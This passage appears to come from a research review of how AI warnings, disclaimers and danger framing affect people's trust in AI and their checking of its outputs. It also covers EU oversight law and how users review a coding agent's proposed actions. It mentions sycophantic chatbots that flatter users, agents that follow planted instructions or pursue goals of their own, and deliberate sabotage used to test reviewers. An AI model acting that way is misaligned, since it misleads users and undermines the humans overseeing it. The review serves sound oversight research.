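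Denecke and Gabarron describe their study as exploratory. Everyone saw the same conversations in the same order. The disclaimers differed in wording and came with different advice, so the study cannot separate the effect of a disclaimer from the effect of the symptoms or the answer.

The randomised experiments provide little evidence that disclaimers backfire. Nahar and colleagues found that warned participants rated false answers lower. In the study by Bo and colleagues, people who saw the disclaimer thought the advice was less helpful. On the LSAT questions, their confidence rose less after they followed bad advice than after they followed good advice. The trial by Kıyak and colleagues is too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

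A disclaimer could still plausibly backfire by making a chatbot seem more credible. Blanchard and colleagues cite consumer research in which thinking about a persuader's tactics increased the persuader's credibility when the tactics seemed credible. They add that nobody has studied whether people find the disclaimers on organisations' AI advisers credible or manipulative. Researchers could test this by showing people the same wrong answers with and without a disclaimer, then measuring their confidence and how often they follow the answers.

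### From doubting an answer to checking it

Blanchard and colleagues' review covers chatbots that answer on behalf of an organisation, such as an airline's customer-service assistant. It distinguishes reliance from two steps that may come before it. *Scepticism* is recognising that an answer may need checking, and *verification* is checking it against another source. A customer may doubt an answer about refunds but follow it anyway because finding the policy would take too long.

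The review classifies all 18 of its studies as examining reliance, but only six as examining verification and two as examining scepticism. If warned and unwarned people follow an AI equally often, most of these studies cannot show at which step the warning failed.

The review contains no new data, and it found little research on organisations' own chatbots in real use. Most of the research it covers used simulated tasks with general-purpose models, so its conclusions about customers' scepticism are partly a guess about how those results apply to organisations' chatbots. For example, a customer may assume that an airline has already checked its chatbot's answers about the airline's own rules. The airline's marketing can reinforce that assumption, while its disclaimer is meant to weaken it.

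Links to sources make answers easier to check, and Blanchard and colleagues report that they are associated with less reliance on wrong answers. Explanations can make people follow both right and wrong answers more. But people often don't open the links. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which participants clicked on a source only 22% to 28% of the time.

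In one experiment, 208 people decided whether to use an AI's verdict on a factual claim or do more research. They could open the documents behind the verdict with one click on the same screen. Participants said these documents were their most useful source of information, whether the AI was right or wrong. Those who trusted the AI less tended to rely more on the documents, while those who trusted it more tended to rely on its explanations.

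Distrust may therefore be more useful when people have something to check against. The experiment doesn't prove this, because Warren and colleagues did not vary trust or test a disclaimer, and their participants knew their job was to judge the AI. But the results do suggest testing the line "Check important info" together with the relevant passage. In the trial of medical students, participants saw a notice to check, but the ambiguous cases contained nothing that could settle the question.

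### How often chatbots give medical disclaimers

Some chatbots also include disclaimers in their answers, particularly about health. News reports have said that these have almost disappeared, based on figures from *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025). The paper found a disclaimer in 26.3% of answers to medical questions from a model released in 2022, and in 0.97% of answers from models released in 2025.

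The researchers asked each model 500 questions based on common health searches, three times each, and searched the answers for statements such as "I am not qualified to give medical advice". They tested every model in early 2025, so the years refer to when the models came out. Only one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, represents 2022. The averages for 2023 and 2024 were 12.4% and 7.5%, so the decline doesn't depend entirely on that model.

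Sharma and colleagues report that the rate of disclaimers on medical images fell from 19.6% for models released in 2023 to 1.05% for those released in 2025. The 2025 figure doesn't match their results for individual models. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash added a disclaimer to 69% of chest X-rays and about 26% of mammograms and skin images, while the other three models from 2025 almost never did. Averaging all four gives about 10%, which would mean that disclaimers on images became about half as common and, in 2025, came mostly from Gemini.

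The measured rate of disclaimers also depends heavily on what counts as one. Sharma and colleagues did not count advice to see a doctor, because it doesn't state the model's own limits. Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026) did count it in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*. Of the 908 answers they collected from four models in July 2025, 97% included advice to consult a medical professional, at least if symptoms continued or got worse.

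Three models, GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3 and Grok 3, appear in both studies. Grok 3 gave no disclaimers by the first study's definition, but 89% of its answers in the second explicitly told people to see a professional, sometimes urgently. The studies also asked different questions: Reis and colleagues used messages from patients describing undiagnosed symptoms, for which a referral is a natural answer, while the other study included questions about drug interactions and test results.

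In newer models, the use of disclaimers varies greatly with the type of request. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* examined answers about low back pain from models including ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. It found health disclaimers in 83% of 250 answers to written questions, but in only 28% of 50 answers that involved images. ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet included one in every answer to a written question and in none of the image answers. The study used only five image questions, all about one complaint, so the result may not hold for other images. Together, the three studies contradict the claim that chatbots have stopped giving medical cautions, but they support the narrower claim that many models released by early 2025 rarely said they were not doctors.

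Nobody outside the companies knows why medical disclaimers became rarer. O'Donnell's *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren’t doctors* quotes the MIT researcher Pat Pataranutaporn, who suggests that companies may be trying to win users' trust as they compete for customers. Sharma and colleagues also found that models that interpreted images more accurately gave fewer disclaimers. Companies may have decided that better models need fewer warnings, or newer models may simply be both more accurate and trained differently.

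A disclaimer helps a user decide what to check only if it appears more often on risky answers. Reis and colleagues found that all four models gave stronger referrals for more urgent symptoms, which is useful to a patient, but the urgency of a symptom doesn't show whether the model's answer is wrong. In *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies*, which used ten fictional eye emergencies, DeepSeek R1 was hardly any more likely to add a disclaimer in the cases where more of its answers were potentially harmful, so users could not have relied on a missing disclaimer as a sign that an answer was safe.

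### What the standing notices say

The notice under a chat window isn't part of the model's answer, so studies that collect answers through an API, as Sharma and colleagues did, don't capture it. A chatbot whose answers never include a disclaimer that it isn't a doctor may still display a notice that it makes mistakes.

ChatGPT's notice has become shorter and more general. In 2023 it warned of inaccurate information about people, places or facts, which gave users a slightly better idea of what might be wrong. The later version warns only of mistakes, but tells users to check important information, without explaining how. The experiments tested these wordings on different tasks, so they cannot show which works better. Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini have carried similar short notices asking users to double-check answers.

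Organisations that offer a chatbot under their own name may warn users even less. *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (2025) describes a university chatbot that, unlike ChatGPT, had no persistent warning about false information. The researchers expected its users to be less cautious and to notice fewer hallucinations, both because the warning was missing and because the chatbot carried the university's branding. A simple comparison with ChatGPT could not separate these two effects. The university could test the warning's effect by showing it to a random half of its users, planting a few known errors in practice exercises, and comparing how many each half catches.

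## Telling users that an AI is manipulative, harmful or a danger to humanity

In a few experiments, researchers have gone beyond warning people that a chatbot makes mistakes. They have told people that an AI would try to deceive them, that it would harm their work or their relationships, or that AI might one day threaten humanity. Some of these messages lowered trust or raised concern. The experiments provide almost no evidence on whether people then catch more errors, because most of them contained no errors to catch.

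### One chatbot with three supposed motives

In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness* (Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues, 2023), 310 people talked to a mental-health chatbot for about half an hour and decided whether they would recommend it to a friend. Beforehand, one group read that the chatbot had no motives, another that it cared about their well-being, and a third that it had malicious intentions and would try to deceive them. About half the participants used a chatbot built on GPT-3, an early large language model, and the rest used ELIZA, a simple 1960s program that follows fixed rules.

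People were much more likely to believe the flattering description than the threatening one. MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?* reports that 88% of the "caring" group and 79% of the "no motives" group believed what they had read, compared with 44% of the "manipulative" group. Axios' *Placebo effect shapes how we see AI* (2023) gives 24% for the "manipulative" group, which fits the data better. The averages in the study's supplement imply that only 16 of the 160 people who used GPT-3 thought it was manipulative, regardless of which description they had read. About 52 of the 160 had read the manipulative description, so at most 31% of them believed it.

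The supplement gives these average ratings from people who used GPT-3, on a scale from 1 to 7:

| | "Manipulative" | "No motives" | "Caring" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot is trustworthy | 3.81 | 4.59 | 5.13 |
| It is empathetic | 3.88 | 4.15 | 5.24 |
| It gave effective mental-health advice | 3.58 | 3.65 | 4.52 |
| I would recommend it to a friend | 3.83 | 3.89 | 4.83 |
| I want to talk to it again | 3.48 | 3.63 | 4.52 |

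Compared with the "no motives" description, the manipulative description lowered trust by about 0.8 points (p ≈ .04, uncorrected for multiple comparisons). It hardly changed the other ratings, including how willing people were to recommend the chatbot. People who had read it didn't have significantly shorter conversations or report putting in more effort, so they apparently neither avoided the chatbot nor worked harder at judging it.

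With ELIZA, the descriptions made no significant difference to trust, which was around 2 out of 7 in every group. Participants strongly agreed that ELIZA often said things that didn't make sense, so they had little need of a description to judge it.

Pataranutaporn and colleagues also describe a feedback loop, in which users treat a chatbot according to what they believe about it and the chatbot responds in kind. Among GPT-3 users who thought it was manipulative, both the users' and the chatbot's messages became more negative over time. Among those who thought it was caring, only the chatbot's messages showed any sign of becoming more positive, although Pataranutaporn told Scientific American that people who think an AI is caring become more positive towards it.

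The evidence for the negative half of the loop comes from those 16 people. Their messages became about 0.09 more negative over 40 messages, on a scale from −1 to 1. The researchers grouped people by what they believed after the conversation, so a bad conversation may have convinced some users that the chatbot was manipulative. If the loop is real, a suspicious supervisor and a trusting one would see different behaviour from the same system, which would complicate supervision.

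Liu suggested to MIT News that the negative description led people to form their own opinions, which would be good for supervision. But people who ignored the description would also have formed their own opinions, and the experiment had no wrong answers that could show who was paying closer attention.

### A sham AI that supposedly makes people worse

Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do the same*, told people that an AI would harm their performance. They tested 66 people and analysed the answers of 64. A letter flashed on a screen for a twentieth of a second, and participants pressed a key to show which of two letters it had been. Participants were told that in half of the 400 trials an AI would adjust the pace to their stress, using electrodes on their fingers, but there was no AI.

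One group read that the system was "reliable" and "safe" and had improved earlier users' performance and reduced their stress. The other read that it was "unreliable" and "risky" and had worsened performance and raised stress. On average, both groups expected to do better with the AI. Across estimates made before and after the task, participants put their score at about 142 out of 200 with the AI and 130 without it. Their actual accuracy hardly differed, at 90.1% when they thought the AI was on and 89.4% when they thought it was off, and they answered only about 7 milliseconds faster when they thought it was on.

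Kloft and colleagues analysed these answers with a drift-diffusion model. In this model, evidence for one answer or the other builds up, with random noise, until it reaches a boundary and the person responds. The drift rate, v, is how fast the evidence builds up. The boundary separation, α, is how much evidence the person requires before answering. In the simplest version of the model,

share correct = 1 / (1 + e^(−αv))

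average decision time = (α / 2v) × (e^(αv) − 1) / (e^(αv) + 1)

With α = 1.1 and v = 2, a person is right 90% of the time and takes 220 milliseconds to decide. Raising α by 10% increases accuracy to 92% but slows decisions to 253 milliseconds, because the person is being more careful. Raising v by 10% also increases accuracy to 92%, but it speeds decisions up to 209 milliseconds, because the person is taking in the evidence better. The model can therefore separate caution from better use of evidence, much as signal detection separates readiness to reject from discrimination.

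When participants thought the AI was on, they took in evidence slightly faster (higher v) and required slightly more of it (higher α), perhaps because they felt more confident or wanted to be accurate. The description they had read affected neither measure, but the model's estimate of the time they needed to see the letter and press the key was slightly shorter after the negative description. The warning may have made people more alert, but Kloft and colleagues point out that other factors easily distort this estimate.

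They conclude that a negative description doesn't stop people from expecting AI to help. But it may have lowered their expectations somewhat. The negative group's expectations were about half a point lower on a seven-point scale, with an interval from roughly no difference to a full point. Only 27 of the 64 participants fully believed in the AI, which would also have weakened the effect of any description.

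An online replication suggests that many people don't take in a negative description. All 90 people in the analysis read that the AI would make them perform worse, but only 46 had to answer questions about the text correctly before continuing. The other 44 expected about 20 more right answers out of 200 with the AI than without it. The 46 who were tested on the text expected about 3 more, which was indistinguishable from no difference, although they still expected to be faster with the AI. When explaining their answers, many participants assumed that AI helps. The replication measured only expectations, since nobody went on to do the task.

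High expectations do not reliably change performance either. In von Felten, Müller and Schöning's *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026), 28 people clicked on targets with an ordinary mouse. They expected to do better when they believed AI was assisting the mouse, but their performance did not improve.

None of these sham systems gave advice, so participants had no AI errors to catch. Like the chatbot experiment, these studies show what people expect from an AI and how they behave around it, but they don't measure supervision.

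### Labels that warn of flattery and harm

The experiment closest to danger framing in everyday use concerns sycophantic AI, which flatters users and agrees with them even when they are wrong. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified.

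One group saw no label, while the others saw a banner above the chat throughout. The first version of the banner said only that the chatbot was AI. The second added that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong, and the third also said that this harms people's relationships and well-being. The plain AI label had no detectable effect on any measure. The table shows how the other two labels changed people's answers compared with no label, in standard deviations.

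| | Flattery warning | Flattery and harm warning |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| How objective it seemed | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief that they were in the right | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.09 (not significant) |
| Intention to repair the relationship | +0.06 (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |

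Adding the sentence about harm did not visibly strengthen the warning. This is the closest thing to a direct comparison between warnings that only describe how an AI fails and warnings that also say the failure is dangerous.

Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that the labels changed how people saw the AI but did not reliably reduce its influence on them. However, the fuller warning lowered people's belief that they were in the right by almost as much as it lowered their trust in the chatbot's performance, so the contrast is less sharp than that conclusion suggests. The researchers had decided in advance to call a label ineffective only if the data ruled out an improvement of 0.15 standard deviations. Of the four comparisons in the last two rows, only the fuller warning's effect on the intention to repair the relationship met that standard. Any protection from these labels was probably small,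 but the experiment does not rule it out.

The researchers suggest that the labels failed because people still felt just as understood and cared for. People may also accept that a bias affects others while doubting that it affects them. A supervisor who hears that an AI deceives people could likewise assume that it won't deceive them.

The experiment is still not a full test of supervision, because it can't show whether warned people became better at telling flattery from sound judgement. Nobody can score who was in the right in a private quarrel, and no group talked to a chatbot that gave balanced advice.

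### Assistants with views of their own

In *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (2026), 2,582 people wrote about social issues with an AI that suggested ways to complete their sentences. The suggestions favoured one side, and people's attitudes moved towards it. Most participants noticed neither the bias nor its influence on them. Warning them about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the shift.

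*Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* found that a description of an AI's values did change how people wrote. The researchers asked GPT-4o 15 questions from the World Values Survey, such as how important family and religion are, and put its answers in a bar chart. Then 149 people in India and the United States each wrote two short texts with the help of GPT-4o's suggestions.

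The AI supplied 36.4% of the final text for people who saw no chart and 23.8% for people who saw the chart before doing anything else. Two other groups answered the survey questions themselves before seeing a chart. One group saw the same chart, and the other saw a chart comparing their own answers with the AI's. Neither group relied on the AI significantly less than people who saw no chart.

Even the one significant result is fragile, because the test seems to have treated each person's two texts as independent. If people's reliance on the AI in one text correlated with their reliance in the other at above about .4, the result would no longer meet the threshold the researchers had set.

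The researchers suggest that the chart made people realise the AI might not represent them, so they used more of their own words. This fits with the finding that people whose social values differed more from the AI's tended to rely on it less. But the chart that showed both sets of values side by side didn't work best, as it should have if awareness of the difference was the cause. The researchers' explanation is that the comparison made the AI seem more like a person, and therefore more trustworthy.

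Most of the suggestions expressed no position on the values in the chart, so participants were probably responding to the description of the AI rather than to anything in the text. The experiment is some evidence that a claim about an AI's character can reduce reliance even if it doesn't identify an error. It doesn't show that people rejected the suggestions they should have, and describing an AI as having unfamiliar values is much milder than calling it dangerous.

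### News that AI could end humanity

AI researchers and company leaders publicly warned about the dangers of advanced AI in autumn 2026, so many supervisors may hear news reports describing AI as dangerous before an employer tells them anything about the system they will check.

Short arguments about AI catastrophe don't change most people's views much. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* found that people raised their estimate of the chance of disaster in 20% of responses to an argument, lowered it in 15% and left it unchanged in 65%. In an earlier, smaller round that showed counterarguments under each argument, three times as many people lowered their estimate as raised it.

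A live event had a larger effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (2026) reports that the audience's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe, if AI develops unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. People who knew less about the subject beforehand changed their estimates more. But the audience had chosen to attend, and there was no comparison group.

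Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes, as some critics fear. They ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five news headlines about either catastrophic risks, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or benefits, while a control group read none.

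Reading the headlines about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause one by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently change concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this result narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests and did not recur in the third experiment. In every group, people thought present harms were more likely than catastrophic ones.

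This is mildly reassuring for supervision, since a reviewer who worries about extinction probably won't stop caring about ordinary errors. But Hoes and Gilardi measured people's opinions, not how they use AI. Someone can worry about extinction and still accept a chatbot's summary of a meeting without checking it, because the warning gives them no particular reason to doubt the summary.

Evidence of a more immediate harm, such as bias, can also lower people's trust in AI outputs. In *GLEaN* (2026), average trust fell from 3.64 to 3.13 after people saw evidence of bias in image generators. The study compared the same people before and after, so some may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

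Companies could check their own records for an effect of the autumn warnings, such as a change in how often users open a cited source or reject an AI agent's proposed action. Even a clear change would be hard to attribute to the warnings, because the AI systems and the work people give them also change from month to month.

### Reasons to check and reasons to give up

Danger framing could plausibly make people check more or check less, and the same calculation can produce either result. Checking an output is worthwhile if

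p × q × L > k

Here p is the probability that the output is wrong, q is the probability that a check would reveal the error, L is the loss that catching it would prevent, and k is the effort of checking. Suppose 5% of outputs are wrong, a check finds 80% of errors, a missed error wastes an hour of work, and a check takes three minutes. A check then saves an average of 2.4 minutes, less than the time it takes, so it isn't worth doing. If a missed error would waste ten hours, a check saves an average of 24 minutes and is worth doing.

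The best argument for danger framing is that it raises L, the loss a reviewer expects from a missed error. In this example, a reviewer who thinks a missed error loses an hour should stop checking once the error rate falls below about 6%, while one who thinks it loses ten hours should continue until the rate falls below about 0.6%. An honest message about errors can't keep reviewers checking a very reliable system, because a low error rate is a reason to stop. Danger framing also makes a good record less reassuring, and it could direct attention to the outputs that could do the most harm. A reviewer of AI-written code, for instance, might spend less time on untidy formatting and more on a change to who can read a database.

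The argument against this message is that it may also lower q, because a reviewer who hears that an AI can deceive experts may decide that they have no chance of catching it. If they think a check would reveal only one error in 20, each check saves 1.5 minutes on average even when a missed error wastes ten hours, so giving up is sensible. Research on fear appeals predicts this problem when a message describes a threat but offers no workable response.

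Warnings about extinction may be especially easy to dismiss. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that such messages fail to mobilise the public partly because people avoid thinking about death and see no connection to their own lives. They tested messages on 1,063 people and report that concern rises more when messages deal with jobs, relationships and mental health. Their aim was to engage the public in AI policy, but someone supervising an AI could also dismiss a warning that seems remote from the task.

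Danger framing could also lower p by making an AI seem more competent. Users may assume that an AI capable of threatening humanity wouldn't make simple mistakes, such as getting a date wrong. None of these experiments tested that inference directly. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines made people see AI as more capable of causing catastrophe, which is different from seeing it as more accurate at work. Von Felten and colleagues cite research in which people judged the same system to be more competent when it was labelled "AI" than when it was given labels such as "computer". Talk of motives may also make people attribute more of a mind to the system. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them*, showed that a short video can change such beliefs, though their videos presented AI as a machine, a tool or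 a companion, not as a threat.

Finally, worried people may avoid the tool, which protects them from its errors but doesn't help them supervise it. If an organisation lets its staff choose whether to use the tool, the most worried may leave the checking to colleagues who took the warning less seriously. Evidence of avoidance is slight so far. The flattery warnings made people a little less likely to say they would use the chatbot again, but people who read that a chatbot was manipulative talked to it for about as long as everyone else.

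The evidence so far suggests that a sentence or two warning users that an AI is dangerous is unlikely to produce a large benefit or a large backlash. In most of these experiments, such messages changed opinions slightly and behaviour hardly at all. But the participants had little at stake and no method for checking, and a professional responsible for an AI's work might take the same message more seriously.

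### The missing experiment

Researchers do not appear to have published an experiment in which they told reviewers that a model may be misaligned, meaning that it may pursue goals its developers didn't intend, and then counted the errors the reviewers caught. Researchers who warned people about ordinary errors have measured wrong diagnoses, missed alarms and collisions, while those who warned about motives or harm have mostly measured trust, attitudes and how much of an AI's text people keep.

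Researchers could test this without much difficulty by giving the same AI outputs to four groups. The first would receive no message, the second the AI's error rate, the third a warning that the AI might be misaligned, and the fourth the same warning with a method for checking the outputs. If only the fourth group caught more errors than the first, the warning would seem to be useful only when users also have a way to act on it.

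The outputs would have to include correct work, honest mistakes and deliberate errors designed to look convincing, because telling people that an AI is dangerous might help them find sabotage but distract them from ordinary mistakes. The study could also ask reviewers how likely they thought errors were, how much harm an error could do and whether they could find one, to show which of these beliefs the message had changed.

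About 80 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the average catch rate from 50% to 60%, if each reviewer sees 20 wrong outputs and reviewers' underlying catch rates have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Researchers should ask participants beforehand what they have heard about AI, since people in the group without a message may have seen the public warnings. They should also spread the work over several weeks, because a single session can't test the main argument for danger framing, which is that it could keep people checking through a long run of good outputs.

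## Human review of AI agents and the legal duty to know about automation bias

The evidence for warnings is mixed, but human oversight already relies on users' awareness. The European Union's AI Act will require that people who oversee certain AI systems can remain aware of automation bias, and the makers of AI agents have relied on users to notice when an agent asks permission to do something harmful.

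### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act bans some uses of AI outright and sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems. High-risk systems include safety components of regulated products such as medical devices, and systems that organisations use in sensitive areas such as hiring, education and credit scoring. Under Article 14, providers (the companies that develop these systems) must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, lists five things that overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

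- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for problems
- "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on its output, which the Act calls automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, left this wording unchanged but postponed when it applies. Systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring tools, must comply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. Systems that are high-risk because they belong to a regulated product must comply from 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by then are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The Commission can limit how Article 14 applies to some products whose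 own safety rules protect people at least as well.

The Act's AI literacy duty, in Article 4, covers all AI systems and has applied since February 2025. It originally required organisations to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. Since 27 July 2026, they have only had to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", without guaranteeing that anyone reaches a specific level. EU lawmakers explained that the stricter duty did not suit every organisation and particularly burdened small ones. An organisation can now probably comply by offering a suitable course, whether or not its staff catch more errors afterwards. In guidance on the original wording, the European Commission warned that merely asking staff to read a system's instructions might be ineffective.

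### Requiring awareness without showing that it works

In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) believe that Article 14 is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. They mainly criticize it for requiring providers to make awareness of the bias possible rather than to reduce the bias. A provider might treat this as a duty to notify people and add a paragraph to the manual. Researchers are still unsure what causes automation bias in high-risk uses of AI and what prevents it. Some likely remedies, such as a lighter workload, don't involve awareness.

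The duty also applies only to providers, who control the interface and the instructions. The organisation that uses the system could also act on the bias, because it controls workload, training and working conditions. Article 26 requires that organisation to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, but it doesn't mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that courts could read the two articles together, so that both parties have to address the bias.

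Enforcement would be difficult even then. If a loan officer approves a bad recommendation, no one can tell from that decision alone whether the officer deferred to the AI or would have made the same mistake without it. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine evidence such as how quickly overseers decided. In areas such as hiring, people may not even agree on which decision was right.

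A provider might also overcorrect by encouraging overseers to doubt every output. Overseers would then reject more outputs without getting better at telling good ones from bad (in signal detection terms, their criterion would shift but their discrimination would not improve). The organisation would lose the good outputs they rejected, and the people affected by those decisions could suffer too.

One reply to these criticisms is that awareness is only one of the five abilities, and that Article 14 requires oversight as a whole to be effective. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) treats awareness as one part of effective oversight. Laux and Ruschemeier also argue that a provider's measures must be judged by their effectiveness, so on their own reading a paragraph in the manual would not be enough.

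Some evidence also suggests that awareness of automation bias helps. Students in Skitka's flight simulation who were ordered to check the system and had the bias explained to them followed fewer wrong directions, but they missed just as many events that the system failed to announce. Article 14 might produce the same pattern, because it defines automation bias as relying too much on a system's *output*. An overseer who has learned this definition may examine the AI's recommendations more closely but still not look for problems the AI left out.

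The reply therefore depends on what providers do about the other four abilities. Technical standards should eventually specify this, but the European standard on human oversight was still in development in December 2025, according to a guide from Spain's AI agency, AESIA (2025). Laux and Ruschemeier propose that standards refer to current research on how people work with AI. They suggest that testing each oversight arrangement for automation bias might be the best approach, although they doubt that lawmakers would require something so expensive for every high-risk system. Unlike course attendance records, such tests could at least measure how many errors overseers catch.

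### Approving an agent's actions

An AI agent carries out a task through a series of actions, such as running code, editing files or sending messages. An *approval prompt* pauses the agent before an action so the user can allow or refuse it. The AI Act doesn't treat a system as high-risk just because it is an agent, so Article 14 won't cover most coding agents, but the literacy duty does cover staff who approve the agents' actions.

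The most detailed public figures are Anthropic's, for its coding agent Claude Code. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of approval prompts and describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August 2026, the figure was 97%, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval before starting work.

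An approval rate of 97% doesn't prove that people are careless. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of all actions. Users may also reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety, such as wanting a different feature. To judge the quality of review, researchers need to know which actions were harmful.

Anthropic commissioned an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. Once per session, the researchers replaced the text of an approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not for what. Only 13.6% of them refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, as one would expect if people habituate to prompts. Some of that drop may instead have occurred because testers who approved everything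 quickly reached 50 prompts more often.

These testers had little reason to care what happened to the code, so developers working on their own projects would probably catch more. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it was promoting an automated alternative to the prompts. But the testers missed a clearly dangerous command 86% of the time, so even much better reviewers would miss many.

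Many users had already stopped reviewing every action. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions started with approval prompts off, and that by June 2026 about half of active command-line users had written a rule letting some commands run without a prompt. In August, Anthropic made an automated check the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. The check allows safe actions and blocks risky ones, so most of these users no longer see a prompt for each action unless they choose to.

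### What changes with experience

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an earlier Anthropic analysis of how people's use of Claude Code changes with experience. New users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its work steps compared with about 5% for new users.

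Anthropic's explanation is that people change how they supervise, from approving each step and so rarely needing to interrupt, to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, and would be a sensible use of attention if experienced users stepped in at the right moments, but the figures can't show whether they do. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32% of interruptions). Another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The comparison is also between different groups of people, and those who were uneasy about the agent may have stopped using it long before their 750th session.

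Among developers who connected to Anthropic's models directly, 87% of agents' actions on simple tasks had some form of human oversight, but only 67% did on complex tasks. People may oversee agents less on complex tasks because approving every step would take too long, but mistakes on those tasks are also the hardest to spot afterwards.

No published study appears to have tested whether warning people before they start using an agent changes what they approve. The testers received no such warning, so their poor performance doesn't show that a warning would fail. Even if a warning did make people more careful, harmful actions would still be hard to catch because they are rare.

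### The arithmetic of rare errors

In the earlier example, a warning that moved only the criterion raised the share of bad outputs rejected (H) from 0.50 to 0.74 and the share of good outputs rejected (F) from 0.10 to 0.26. If p is the share of actions that are harmful, the cost of such a warning in false alarms (good outputs rejected) is

extra false alarms per extra catch = (rise in F ÷ rise in H) × (1 − p) ÷ p

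If one action in 1,000 is harmful, the same warning costs about 670 false alarms for each extra harmful action caught.

| Harmful actions | Extra false alarms per extra catch | Time lost at one minute each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 2.7 | 3 minutes |
| 1 in 100 | 67 | 1 hour |
| 1 in 1,000 | 670 | 11 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6,700 | 112 hours |

It is reasonable to spend eleven hours preventing the deletion of a company's customer database, but not preventing an untidy folder. A warning that only makes people more suspicious can therefore be worthwhile even when harmful actions are rare, as long as those actions would do severe damage.

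Keeping people suspicious is the harder problem. About one in 200 of this reviewer's refusals stops a harmful action before the warning, compared with about one in 350 afterwards. Someone who refuses hundreds of harmless actions in a row, and has to redo or explain each one, will probably start approving them again.

The ratio of false alarms to extra catches depends on how reviewers perform before the warning. Real users refuse about 3% of prompts, and Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. Combining these figures, which come from different people doing different work, gives a d′ of about 0.8 and a c of about 1.5. This describes a reviewer who is bad at recognising danger and very reluctant to refuse. A warning that lowered c to 1.0 would double the share of harmful actions caught, but only to 27%. It would also add about 390 false alarms per extra catch, fewer than in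 the first example.

### When the reviewer can't judge the work

A warning can help even less if the reviewer cannot tell harmful actions from harmless ones (a d′ of zero). Any extra refusals are then effectively random, so if one action in 1,000 is harmful, each extra catch brings 999 false alarms on average.

Sometimes the reviewer lacks information rather than general skill. Anthropic describes a case where a user told an agent to cancel "my job", meaning a task running on shared computers. The agent tried to cancel the job with the closest matching name, which could have belonged to someone else. A user who sees only the job's name in a prompt may not recognise the mistake, however wary they are. Showing the owner's name beside it would help more than a reminder that agents make mistakes.

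Knowing an agent's motives might not help much at this point either. Anthropic distinguishes between agents that are overeager, make honest mistakes, follow instructions planted by an attacker or pursue a goal of their own, but its defence in all four cases is to block the harmful action. A user deciding whether to approve a single command likewise needs to know what the command will do and whether they asked for it.

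Other reviewers lack time. Anthropic says that reviewers can face dozens or hundreds of approval prompts a day. Spending a minute on each of 200 prompts would take over three hours, which would remove much of the benefit of using an agent. Spending five seconds on each would take about 17 minutes, but that is rarely long enough to work out what an unfamiliar script does.

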